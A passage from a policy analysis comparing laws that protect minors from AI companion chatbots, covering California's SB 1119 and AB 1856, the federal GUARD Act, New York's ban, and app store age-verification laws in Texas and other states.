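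The committee changed who the bill covers. The original made it a crime to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, certain dangers to minors. That could have covered a company that only trained the model. The new version limits the crime to those who make a chatbot publicly available, and it applies the civil duties to companies that offer one to consumers. A model developer that sells only to other businesses would probably fall outside both.

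The committee also limited the age checks to AI companions. The original version required them for every chatbot account, so an adult would have needed to prove their age to get help with a spreadsheet. The new version raises the maximum fines from $100,000 to $250,000.

The bill's rules on age checks follow the logic of the restaurant analogy. A company could rely on age information from an operating system or app store account if it came from a verified identity document. It could also hire an outside firm to do the checks, but it would remain liable.

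The GUARD Act passed committee unanimously on April 30, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11, 2026, and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Congress also has other child-safety bills to reconcile. The House passed a package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), and a Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

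### New York

New York has taken both approaches. Its 2025 law, S-3008C, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm among users of all ages, and to tell users they are talking to AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. In June 2026 the legislature passed S 9051, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill still needed the governor's approval at that point.

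| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | GUARD Act | New York S 9051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for minors | Allowed, with break reminders and limits on sexual content | Allowed, with time limits and other default settings | Banned | Banned |
| Who can enforce it | People injured by a violation | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general, for court orders | State attorney general |
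| Penalty or damages | At least $1,000 in damages | Up to $15,000 per affected child, or actual damages | Up to $250,000 per violation | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Status | In force; SB 1119 removes its rules on known minors | Enacted September 2026; most duties start July 2027 | Awaiting a Senate vote | Passed by the legislature June 2026 |

A ban is easier to check than a list of design rules, since an inspector only has to find out whether a minor can get in. But it also has greater drawbacks. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion, and a Stanford study in which 3 percent of young adults using a companion chatbot said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. The Stanford study relied on users' own accounts and did not cover children, so it is weak evidence of a benefit to minors. It does suggest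 that some people turn to these products when in distress, and a ban would not give them another source of help.

### What companies did on their own

Character.AI went further than California now requires. After Garcia sued in 2024, the company introduced a separate model for users under 18, a notice after an hour of use and weekly activity reports for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s by November 25. In the meantime, it capped their use at two hours a day. Teenagers could still use the app to make things with the characters, such as videos and stories. The company combined its own age-prediction system with outside age-check tools to find underage users.

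Character.AI said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls work perfectly. That concern goes beyond the model's answers, because a lonely 14-year-old could spend a whole evening talking to a chatbot that refuses every sexual request.

The change also shows how quickly a deployer can act, since the company took less than a month to withdraw its main feature from a whole age group. It is much less clear whether the teenagers were better off, because Character.AI has not announced how many of them stayed by giving a false age, how many moved to other companion apps or whether their wellbeing changed. They could easily move to Replika or Nomi, which have published no method for finding minors.

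SB 1119 may encourage other companies to exclude children. An operator that does so still has to determine users' ages and publish a description of its method, but it avoids the required risk assessments, default settings and audits. For a small company, excluding minors may cost less than making the product safe for them.

Other platforms have kept young users but restricted what they can do. After a Senate hearing about the sexual exploitation of children on Roblox, a gaming platform, the company responded that it requires age checks for chat, gives users under 16 accounts with protective defaults and blocks images and video in chat (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). These safeguards may have reduced the danger, but a company's list of measures cannot show by how much.

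### Small operators

More than 100 companion apps are on the market, and a new company can launch one quickly by renting a model. Regulators would have to find each operator, work out who owns it and enforce a judgment against it, possibly in another country. Apple and Google cannot avoid American courts. This is the most practical argument for putting some duties on companies higher up the supply chain.

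Limiting duties by size makes the work manageable, but it can leave out the riskiest products. SB 1119's $500 million exemption depends on the operator's revenue, not on what its chatbot does. For the first few years, audits will fall mostly on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, while a small romantic companion app may be exempt. Winecoff and Cooper's proposal would avoid this, because a service could be covered for its risk to young people alone.

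Small operators must still comply with the rest of SB 1119, including the time limits and crisis protocol. Families and prosecutors can sue them without waiting for an audit, although a family has to learn of the violation first. The law also requires every covered operator to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and the attorney general must open a public complaints channel by January 2028. A group like PIRG could use both.

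SB 1119 makes a small operator evaluate how its chatbot might harm children, but places no matching duty on the model's supplier and gives the operator no right to see the supplier's safety tests. If the supplier refuses to share them, the operator has to run its own tests or switch models.

### The incentive to keep users talking

A deployer that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to resist limits. The most effective safeguards, such as ending a session or switching off notifications, may also cost it the most revenue. Critics of self-regulation therefore doubt that deployers will protect children unless the law forces them to.

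SB 1119 addresses some of these incentives by banning tactics that build dependence, such as telling a child to come back often. It also forbids operators to sell a child's chatbot data or use what the child wrote to target advertising. Some of the wording will be hard to enforce. For example, an operator has to take "reasonable measures" against praise that is "disproportionate to the context", and companies and parents will disagree about how much praise is too much.

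The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *People-First Chatbot Bill* would treat chatbots as products, so their makers would be liable for harm as a manufacturer is for a faulty airbag. The group says the bill would not outlaw chatbots. Liability would give companies a financial reason to make chatbots safer, though it works best when a victim can identify the harm and prove what caused it.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have sought wording that exempts some of their key products from these laws. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in early 2026 and found that all resembled a law Oregon had just passed. The bills in every state but Georgia exempted chatbots housed inside another service, which could let Google and Meta avoid the rules. Google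 had backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

Some of these bills also had the weakness that SB 1119 removed from California law. Hawaii's applied the rules for children only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only account holders. A child using a chatbot without an account might get no protection, even if the conversation made their age obvious. Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued instead that Hawaii's rule might push companies to check everyone's age and collect more data about them. Requiring companies to know users' ages does reduce users' privacy in this way. SB 1119 also permits the alternative of protecting all users as if they were children.

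### Which chatbots count

Adam Raine had turned to ChatGPT, a general assistant, for schoolwork. Adam's Law, which his case inspired, borrows its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. The definition covers AI systems that give human-like responses, have human-like features, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT may well qualify, but the Future of Privacy Forum warned that the definition leaves companies unsure about general-purpose products, so OpenAI could dispute whether the law applies to ChatGPT.

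The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would require age checks for chatbots that behave like companions, whereas California's test is what a chatbot is capable of. To be covered by the federal requirement, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and must also show persistent affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures or present itself as a character. A company could avoid the age checks by removing those features, which is much of what the sponsors want. Minors could still use a general assistant without them, but it would be subject to the bill's disclosure rules and its criminal provisions on sexual content and self-harm.

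Either definition can also catch harmless products. A language-learning app might have a friendly cartoon character that chats with pupils and remembers their families and hobbies. That character could count as a companion under the GUARD Act, although the app might qualify for the exclusion for chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject. SB 243 excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit content. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad.

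Lawmakers could avoid much of the difficulty by attaching duties to features. For example, any chatbot that sends a child unprompted messages would have to follow the notification rule, whether it was a tutor or a simulated boyfriend. SB 1119 regulates features this way, but only in products that meet the definition of a companion.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) objects more broadly that many bills copy ineffective ideas from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans. She prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms. She also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce conflicting rules that burden companies without protecting children.

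SB 1119 already contains much of what Ambrose recommends, including parental controls and published safety policies, so her argument is stronger against the GUARD Act and New York's ban. Her concern about conflicting rules applies to all three. The GUARD Act would not remove that concern, because it leaves in place any state law that protects users at least as well.

### Whether families can get to court

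A duty on deployers is less useful if the deployer's terms of service keep families out of court. Many of these terms require users to settle disputes in private arbitration. Mollenkamp reports that at the November 2026 hearing on Roblox, Hawley accused the company of using arbitration agreements to keep exploited children out of court. Roblox replied that a legal position on arbitration is not a measure of its safety record.

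Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the senators that a 2022 federal law against forced arbitration for sexual assault victims has gaps. She said Roblox has argued that the law covers only completed physical assaults and does not apply to platforms. The day before, Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced a bill to stop companies from enforcing arbitration agreements when a minor has been harmed online. That bill would help children hurt by chatbots only if a court found that it covered the harm. A separate Hawley-Durbin bill, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, is part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill.

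## The case for age checks and parental consent in app stores

Regulators may struggle to find every small companion app, but on phones nearly all of these apps reach their users through Apple's App Store or Google Play. Supporters of app store laws therefore want Apple and Google to check each customer's age once, ask a parent before a minor downloads anything, and pass the result to the apps.

Joel Thayer argues for app store age checks in *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products* (2025). He heads the Digital Progress Institute, which helped design the App Store Accountability Act, a federal bill similar to measures in several states. His argument starts from Apple and Google's market power. The two companies already review apps before listing them, process purchases and run the phone's family settings, so a duty on them would cover most of the mobile market.

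A single check in the app store would also spare users from sending an identity document to every app maker or its contractor. Meta favours app store checks because they take the work off individual apps, while Google accuses Meta of shifting responsibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law*.

Thayer also argues that the stores already have much of what they need to check ages and get parental consent. Apple does not let children under 13 open an account alone, and it asks the adult who opens one for them for a credit card or government ID. Settlements with the Federal Trade Commission in 2014 required Apple and Google to get express consent before charging customers for purchases inside apps. Thayer infers that the companies can tell adults from children. But the settlements only require consent to charges, and a 15-year-old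 who entered a false birth year can be registered as an adult in either store.

Parents would have a single place to approve or refuse downloads. *App Store Accountability Act* (2026), a Virginia Division of Legislative Services staff study of a proposed state law, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 76 percent of parents called managing their child's phone time important, but only 47 percent limited it. Apple's Ask to Buy feature sends a parent a request for each download. It was optional for users aged 13 to 17 until the Texas law, according to iDrop News' *Texas Forces Apple to Tighten App Store Rules for Minors*.

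Supporters often compare the app store to a corner shop. The sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the Texas law notes that shops must check a customer's age before selling alcohol or cigarettes. Thayer adds that the law makes the shop responsible for this, not Philip Morris. He compares the deployer to the cigarette maker, whereas Winecoff and Cooper compare it to a restaurant. The restaurant comparison fits chatbots better in one respect, because a chatbot's operator can change the product for a child after the download, while a cigarette is the same for every buyer.

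### From account to download in Texas

Texas's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), usually called SB 2420, is the only one of these laws now in force. It places duties on the app store and the app's owner, which for a chatbot is the deployer.

When a person in Texas creates an app store account, the store must use a "commercially reasonable" method to place them in one of four age categories: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. The legislature let stores choose the method. A store that follows widely adopted industry standards, consistently and in good faith, is not liable for mistakes. Orrick's *Texas and Louisiana Join Growing Trend of State Age Verification Laws* (2025) notes that Utah's law, as first passed, gave stores no such protection.

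If the person is a minor, the store must link their account to a parent's or guardian's account. It must also verify that the holder of that second account is an adult with legal authority to make decisions for the child. Legal authority is harder to verify than age, since a credit card is some evidence that its holder is an adult but not that they are the child's parent.

The parent then has to approve every download, app purchase and in-app purchase. Each request must state the app's name, its age rating, the content that led to the rating, and how the app collects and protects personal data. The store may not accept blanket consent for several downloads. Apps for emergency services and crisis hotlines need no parental consent if they collect little data, require no account, and are backed by a government body, nonprofit or authorised emergency service.

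The store must also let the app's owner see each user's age category and whether a parent has consented. The owner must build a system that uses this information, and may use it only to apply age restrictions, comply with the law or set safety features and defaults. The owner must delete the data after verifying the user's age category and any parental consent.

However, SB 2420 does not specify what an app's owner must change for a minor. If a parent has approved a companion chatbot, its owner can learn that the user is 13 and leave the conversation unchanged, unless another law applies. California's SB 1119 does specify what the chatbot must do differently for a child.

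App owners must also assign an age rating to the app and each purchase inside it, and give the store their reasons. They must warn the store before a significant change to their terms or privacy policy, and the store then has to ask parents for consent again. Significant changes include new advertising, new kinds of data collection and material changes to how the app works. Adding long-term memory to a chatbot could qualify, but MacRumors' *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas* (2026) notes that app owners decide for themselves whether a change is significant.

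Texas treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, with penalties of up to $10,000. The law protects an app owner that relies in good faith on the store's age information. This protection could matter a great deal if a child has fooled the store about their age, but a company may find it hard to claim good faith if the child has told its chatbot that they are in ninth grade.

An app owner violates the law if it enforces its terms of service against a minor who accepted them without the required parental consent. This provision can help families challenge arbitration clauses that can keep them out of court, but not if a parent approved the app.

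### Other states and Congress

Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025, followed by Texas and Louisiana that year and Alabama in 2026. The laws all use four age categories, linked parent accounts and consent for each download, but they differ in who can enforce them and which accounts and apps they cover. The Virginia study compares them as they stood in August 2026.

| | Start date or status | Who can enforce it | Distinctive rules |
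|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 2420 | In force since June 2026 | The state and private plaintiffs | New accounts only; does not cover preinstalled apps |
| Utah SB 142, amended by HB 498 | May 6, 2027 | Private plaintiffs only | Covers preinstalled apps; no exemption for emergency apps |
| Louisiana HB 570, amended by HB 977 | July 1, 2027 | Attorney general, after giving 45 days to fix the violation | App owners can rely on the store's signals for parental consent |
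| Alabama HB 161 | January 1, 2027; October 1, 2027 for existing accounts | Attorney general | Covers existing accounts and preinstalled apps |
| Federal bill, S 1586 and HR 3149 | Pending; a House subcommittee advanced it in December 2025 | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Only stores with more than 5 million US users; would override state laws |

The states are still rewriting their laws. Utah amended its version in 2026, partly because of litigation, and Louisiana delayed and reenacted its own before it took effect. Two law firms disagreed about whether the original Louisiana law protected app owners who relied on a store's information. *State App Store Accountability Acts Introduce New Obligations for App Developers* (2025), by Wiley Rein, warned that it did not, while BakerHostetler's *An App Developer’s Guide to App Store Age-Assurance Laws* said that it did. The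 2026 amendment lets owners rely on the store for parental consent.

Florida's legislature rejected a similar bill, and the Virginia study, whose staff had consulted Google, Amazon and industry groups as well as child-safety advocates, advised against requiring any particular approach to age checking for now. The federal bill, which faces the same January 2027 deadline as the GUARD Act, would give companies one national rule but take away the right to sue that Utah and Texas give families.

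### How Apple and Google apply the Texas law

Texas's SB 2420 was due to start in January 2026, but a court challenge delayed it until June, and the Supreme Court has let the state enforce it while the case continues (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

According to Apple, the new Texas rules apply to accounts created on or after June 4, 2026. New users must confirm that they are adults or, if they are under 18, join a Family Sharing group with Ask to Buy turned on for every app, whatever its age rating. Apple also shares every new user's age range with app makers, and no user can turn this off. A parent can later withdraw consent for an app. Adults confirm their age with a credit card or by scanning a government ID, according to Thurrott's *Apple Now Makes Age Verification Mandatory for Using the App Store* (2026).

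Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* gives a slightly earlier cutoff, with age signals for eligible Texas users who created their accounts after May 28, 2026. New Google Play users must verify their age or accept supervision before using the store. Google is also responding to these state laws by estimating age from faces, according to Biometric Update's *Google publishes guidance on Play Age Signals API*. When an app maker declares a significant change, Google asks the parents of supervised users for approval again.

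Limiting the requirements to new accounts leaves a large gap. A child who opened an account at 12 with an adult's birthdate can keep it, and coverage will grow only as people open new accounts. Alabama's law will be a better test because, from October 2027, it will also cover existing accounts.

The Texas version is also more rigid than supporters such as Thayer describe, who writes that parents who want no restrictions on their child's downloads would be free to have none. In Texas, the store may not accept blanket consent, and Apple does not let parents turn off Ask to Buy. The parent of a responsible 17-year-old must therefore approve every app, even a calculator or bus timetable. iDrop News points out that a 17-year-old who lives alone also needs a parent's or guardian's approval, unless a court has removed the legal restrictions of being a minor.

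The Virginia study found that no state had produced evidence that its law worked, and that none of the laws requires companies to collect or publish the data needed to find out. It suggests that stores report how many consent requests parents receive, grant and refuse, and how many downloads the stores block for lack of consent. If parents approved nearly every request within seconds, legislators would have reason to doubt that the requests were protecting anyone.

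### Blocking the whole app

Like an operating system, an app store can only allow or block a whole app, which is a serious limit for general-purpose assistants. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, and a parent asked by the store to approve it for that purpose would have had little reason to refuse. A parent can withdraw consent later, but first has to discover that something is wrong.

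Supporters answer that the age signal partly addresses this. Thayer explains that under the federal bill, a company that receives the signal has actual knowledge of the user's age, so it could not claim ignorance the way operators could under SB 243. This is a strong answer where the law imposes duties on companies that know a user is a minor. For teenagers, it often doesn't, because the main federal children's privacy law covers only children under 13 and regulates data collection, not what a chatbot says.

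The parent's decision also depends on an accurate rating, but ratings are based on answers from app makers, who lose part of their audience if the rating is higher. The Virginia study cites five years of research on Google Play that found hundreds of top apps whose ratings did not at first match their content. Chatbots are even harder to rate, since much of their content does not exist until a user starts typing. Texas makes it a violation to knowingly misrepresent a rating, but that does not cover an honest guess that turns out to be too optimistic. Independent audits, which the Virginia study recommends for the most downloaded apps and those that attract complaints, would help more.

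### Ways around the store

Texas's SB 2420 does not cover AI assistants used in a browser. It defines an app store as a service that distributes apps to mobile devices, so ordinary laptops also appear to be outside the law. Nor does it cover preinstalled apps, which excludes assistants that come with the phone. Utah and Alabama will cover preinstalled apps in 2027, but not assistants used in a browser.

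Thayer's claim that every service goes through one of the two stores is far more accurate for mobile games than for chatbots. Supporters can fairly say that apps are still the main way young people use online services, and that a safeguard can be useful without stopping every child. SB 2420 also leaves social media platforms' existing age-check duties in place. The danger is in treating the store's check as a replacement for the deployer's, because a company that relied on it entirely would know nothing about the age of its web users.

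The store's age check fails on shared family devices, just as an operating system's age signal does, because the store correctly records that an adult downloaded the chatbot even if a child then uses it.

### Consent by habit

A Texas parent with three children may get a consent request for every game, school app and purchase, and another whenever an app changes significantly. The Virginia study warns of consent fatigue, in which people approve repeated requests without reading them. Bloomberg Government's *States Use App Store Controls to Keep Online Content From Minors* notes that an app company's design decision can trigger a new request to a parent's phone. AI products change often, so their owners will have to either ask parents often or decide that few changes are significant.

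Nobody knows how parents will respond to consent requests. Trade groups prefer to let parents choose whether to use controls. CCIA's *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), filed by an association whose members include Apple and Google, argues that those members already provide ample protection through parental controls and age ratings. Supporters can reply that parents underuse optional tools. The Virginia study cites 2025 research in which only 47 percent of parents used parental controls on smartphones, and some relied on their children to set them up. A mandatory request at least reaches parents who don't use these controls, even if some approve it without thinking.

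Sending parents fewer requests would improve the consent process. The Virginia study proposes requiring consent only when an app's rating is above the child's age or the app involves purchases. Parents could also approve everything below a certain rating in advance.

Thayer has a legal reason to resist narrowing the law. A court treated Ohio's parental consent law as a regulation of speech because it singled out certain kinds of websites. Thayer therefore sees an advantage in the App Store Accountability Act treating a Bible app and TikTok alike, since courts may then see it as a rule about contracts with minors. On this theory, the narrower version that would be easiest on parents could be harder to defend. However, the federal judge who first blocked the Texas law treated its breadth as a flaw, and Sellers (2026) reports in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* that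 an appeals court has heard arguments.

### Adults who have to prove their age

An app store has to check everyone's age to identify the minors. SB 2420 requires this check whatever the person wants to download, whereas a shop asks for identification only when someone buys a product such as cigarettes. Apple objects that Texans now have to share personal information even to download a weather or sports scores app.

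In Texas, an adult opening a new Apple Account has to confirm their age and cannot stop Apple from sharing their age range with app makers. This contradicts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim, quoted by Thayer, that "with device-based verification nobody else is inconvenienced". Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that one check by Apple exposes an adult's documents to fewer companies than separate checks by every chatbot, game and social network. But this is only true if the other checks go away, and a chatbot company that also serves people through its website still needs its own method.

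The comparison also depends on how many services would otherwise have to check ages. Someone who uses only banking, map and weather apps might never face an age check under a law aimed at risky products, but would face one under the app store law.

### Two stores or many

Apple and Google can afford age checks more easily than a small rival can, and Texas's SB 2420 has no minimum size that would exempt small stores. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas Is Second State After Utah to Enact App Store Accountability Act* points out that, because Android is open, these laws could cover several store operators, as well as companies that most people wouldn't call app stores. Pillsbury, another law firm, warns that Texas could cover some of them unintentionally. The law's definition of an app store includes any public website that distributes apps from their owners to mobile users. A company that offers its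 own Android app on its own website might therefore have to check users' ages and find minors' parents itself.

This would close one route around the big stores, but it would also make competing with them more expensive. A new store would need an age-check system, a way to verify parents and a channel for sending data to app makers before it had many customers.

Supporters can reply that the federal bill exempts stores with 5 million or fewer American users. SB 2420 bars stores from using its required measures in an "anticompetitive" way, and the protection for good-faith use of industry standards would let a small store buy its checks from a specialist. Samsung and Amazon, which run their own stores, already offer some age-signal or parental-consent tools.

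However, the federal exemption would give a companion app that loses teenage customers at Apple and Google a reason to move to an exempt store, and teenagers a reason to follow it. Removing the exemption would protect teenagers better but put the burden back on small competitors.

Thayer's argument is also in tension with competition policy. He cites antitrust suits against Apple and Google as evidence that they control the mobile market. If those suits open phones to many more stores, a single check will become several, which will weaken his main practical argument. Legislators who have built child protection around Apple and Google may also become less willing to see them lose control.

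### The 14-year-old in Texas

Suppose the 14-year-old from the opening example lives in Texas and gets a first iPhone in late 2026. Typing a false birth year is no longer enough to open an Apple Account as an adult. Without an adult's credit card or ID, the child has to join a Family Sharing group, and the request to download the companion app goes to a parent. If the small company has described its product honestly, the parent sees an 18+ rating and has a clear reason to refuse. Before June 2026, the child could have downloaded the app alone in a minute, so the law makes a real difference here.

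If a company describes its romantic companion as a storytelling app, a parent may think it harmless and approve it. The company then learns that the user is between 13 and 15, but Texas does not require it to turn off the romance, limit hours of use or respond properly to talk of suicide. The parent can revoke consent, but probably has no reason to until the child's behaviour changes or someone reads the chat.

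If the child opened the account two years earlier with a false birth year, Apple does not recheck the year, no request goes to a parent, and the child can download the app as if they were an adult.

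## The case for an age signal from the operating system

Texas requires a parent to approve a child's app downloads. Under a different kind of law, the operating system provider asks for the user's age when someone sets up the device and reports an age range to apps, and each app's owner decides what to change. A 14-year-old could still install a chatbot without a parent's approval, but the company running it would learn that the user was between 13 and 15 and could turn off romantic roleplay while keeping homework help.

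Like a store check, the signal spares families from managing age verification across dozens of sites, as All Tech Is Human's *The Promise and Limits of Device-Level Age Attestation* points out. It can also expose less data, because a company that receives only an age range never handles a passport scan or a selfie. Rescorla and colleagues add that the operating system provider does not need to learn which services the person uses, though some devices may report this to their makers for other reasons.

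Winecoff and Cooper want deployers to keep the main responsibility, but if a law must involve either the operating system or the app store, they prefer the operating system. Every app already relies on the operating system for information about the device. An app store is itself an app, and on most devices people can install software without it.

Some privacy advocates like the idea of an age signal from the operating system because it leaves the decision with the adult who controls the device. *OS-Level Age Attestation is the Good One* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that today's web filters are reactive because someone has to identify and block each source of unsuitable material. With an age signal, apps and browsers that follow the rules would adjust to the user's age from the start.

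A signal is also more realistic than making the device filter content itself. Utah's SB 104 requires phones and tablets to carry a filter for obscene material that switches on for minors. Eric Rescorla explains in *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*, published on Educated Guesswork, that such filters block some harmless sites and miss some harmful ones. Utah's filter covers only the manufacturer's own browsers and search engines, so a user can avoid it by downloading another browser.

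### California's Digital Age Assurance Act

California adopted the signal in October 2025, when Governor Newsom signed AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act. Google and Meta supported the bill, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. The child-safety group Common Sense Media also supported it, and called the signing a very important win in *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025). *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* (Hutnik, VanDruff et al., 2025) describes the bill as a compromise that reportedly won over technology companies that had opposed the Texas and Utah laws.

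The legislature has since amended the act through AB 1856, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the final text. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), still gave that date in late November.

At account setup, the operating system provider must require the account holder (an adult user or a minor's parent or guardian) to enter the birth date or age of the device's main user. Nobody verifies the answer. The provider does not have to check a document, a face or a credit card, or confirm that the person answering is the parent.

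When someone downloads and launches an app, the app's owner must request an age signal from the operating system provider or the app store. The signal places the user in one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. App stores must also request the signal and pass it on to app owners that ask for it.

Once the signal arrives, the law treats the app's owner as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the owner ignores the signal. This also applies to the owner's website if the user has an account there. A chatbot company that learns from its phone app that a user is 14 therefore cannot claim ignorance when the same user logs in through a browser on that phone. According to CalMatters, earlier versions of AB 1856 would have applied this rule only to use of the app on a particular device.

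The signal is the "primary indicator" of age, but an app's owner must use its own information instead if that information is "clear and convincing". For example, a parent may have told a video service that one profile on the family account belongs to a child. Streaming companies had complained that the original law ignored such profiles. Chatbots are a harder case because the text does not settle whether a user's remark about a ninth-grade teacher, or a company's software estimate of the user's age, is clear and convincing.

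As in Texas, the signal does not itself require an app to treat minors differently, but it triggers duties in other laws, such as the federal privacy rules for children under 13 and, from July 2027, the chatbot safeguards in SB 1119. Until then, a companion chatbot operator could learn that a user is 14 and have no California chatbot rule for minors to apply, because SB 243's rules on known minors are apparently gone.

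Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Hutnik and colleagues noted that the 2025 version protected operating system providers and stores, but not app owners, from liability for a wrong signal if they had acted in good faith. AB 1856 extends that protection to app owners.

Coverage of older devices will be patchy. By July 1, 2027, operating system providers must offer a way to enter an age on devices set up before 2027, but the act does not require anyone to use it. By the same date, app owners must request a signal for apps already on those devices, but only if they have updated the app since the start of 2026.

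### How an iPhone answers the request

Apple had already built most of this into its age-range interface before California's law was due to take effect. When an app requests a user's age range, the system shows the user a message describing the information requested, and the user can normally refuse.

Rijo explains that the reply also shows how the age was set. The user or a parent may have declared it, and in some regions Apple can report that it checked a payment card or government ID. Another field shows whether certain parental controls are on.

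This extra detail would help a deployer decide how far to trust the reported age, since an age that a parent entered is better evidence than one that a teenager entered alone. But California allows operating system providers to send, and app owners to request, only the minimum information the law requires, and it is unclear whether that includes the source of the age.

Where the law requires an age signal, Apple uses the age ranges in the statute, and the user may be unable to refuse. An app can also check whether local law imposes age rules on a user. This helps because only about half of apps have permission to see a user's location, according to Educated Guesswork, and a calculator app that suddenly requested it would look suspicious.

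Macs are further behind. In *Declared Age Range API*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the user oleksiikaharov reported that the age range request always failed in a Mac app. An Apple engineer replied that the Texas obligations applied only to iPhone and iPad apps. California's law also covers computers, so Apple will need to provide a signal on Macs.

### The Knight-Georgetown Institute's limits

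In their brief for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Winecoff and Cooper would limit any legal mandate to mobile operating systems. These systems would send an age signal only to apps that request it and have a legal duty to act on it.

They would also require technical privacy guarantees where commercially feasible. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a device prove that a user is over 18 without revealing the birth date or document behind the claim. Users would then not have to rely on a company's promise to handle their data properly. But if the age was only self-declared, the proof would show only that someone had entered it.

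California's law departs from several of these limits.

| The institute's recommendation | California's law from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Hold app owners responsible for protecting minors | Gives app owners actual knowledge of age; other laws set the protections |
| Put any signalling duty on operating systems, not app stores | Puts duties on both |
| Send signals only to apps with a legal duty to act on them | Requires owners of all apps in covered stores to request one |
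| Require cryptographic privacy where feasible | Limits what companies may send and share; requires no cryptography |
| Cover mobile systems only | Covers phones, computers and other general-purpose devices |
| Avoid favouring Apple's and Google's own stores | Forbids companies to favour their own stores, though rival stores depend on the operating system for the signal |

AB 1856 bans anyone from requesting an age signal unless the act or another law requires it. But the act requires every app's owner to request one when a user downloads and launches the app, even if the app is a calculator. The ban would therefore mainly stop parties with no duty under the act, such as an advertising firm that wanted to add age to its profiles.

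In his blog post, Rescorla suggests a better rule, under which an app's owner could either apply the protections for minors to everyone or request the age signal and apply them only to minors. The calculator treats all its users alike, so its owner would never need to request the signal. SB 1119 gives chatbot operators a similar choice, but AB 1856 does not extend it to apps in general.

### False ages

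Biometric Update objects that a 15-year-old setting up a new phone can easily enter a false birth date. Children already do this on social media. Rescorla and colleagues cite research for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which two-fifths of 8- to 12-year-olds with accounts had a listed age of at least 16.

Supporters can reply that the person who sets up a phone is often a parent, whereas a child usually fills in a website's age box alone. A parent who enters the correct age once protects the child in every app that acts on it. A parent who wants the child to have the adult version has to enter a false age deliberately, which is a bigger step than failing to turn on parental controls. Some will, though. In an Australian study that Rescorla and colleagues cite, parents or carers had helped set up 77 percent of the accounts that had false ages.

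Even if a phone is set up with a child's correct age, the child can often restore it to factory settings and enter a new birth year. Rescorla notes that Apple's Screen Time can already prevent this, but he found no mandate that requires such a lock when the user is a minor. California's mandate does not require one, but it does stop app owners from prompting users to change their age, for example after receiving a signal that a user is 14.

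A lock would be an inexpensive improvement on phones, but it would not help with a teenager who buys a phone and sets it up alone. Only a real age check would catch that case. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Why “Device-Only” age checks are a False Choice for lawmakers* (2026) argues that checks by a device and by a service do different jobs and cannot replace each other. The association represents companies that sell age checks, but the argument is sound for products dangerous enough to exclude minors altogether. A signal that reaches most children may still be worth having for safer defaults, even though some will evade it.

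### Shared devices

When a child borrows a parent's tablet, the signal fails for the same reason a store's age check does. California's act does not make anyone liable in that case.

That is fair to companies, which cannot see who is using the tablet, but it means the signal does not protect the child. Separate accounts on the device would help if the operating system linked an age to each one. A chatbot company could also let parents create a child's profile within their own account, and the act would then require the company to treat the age on that profile as better evidence than the signal.

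### Browsers

AB 1856 nearly closed the browser gap. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' May analysis of the bill, *AB 1856* (2026), described a parallel system of age signals for browsers and for websites that other laws already required to verify ages. The EFF read the proposal more broadly and warned that it would make all browsers and websites request users' ages.

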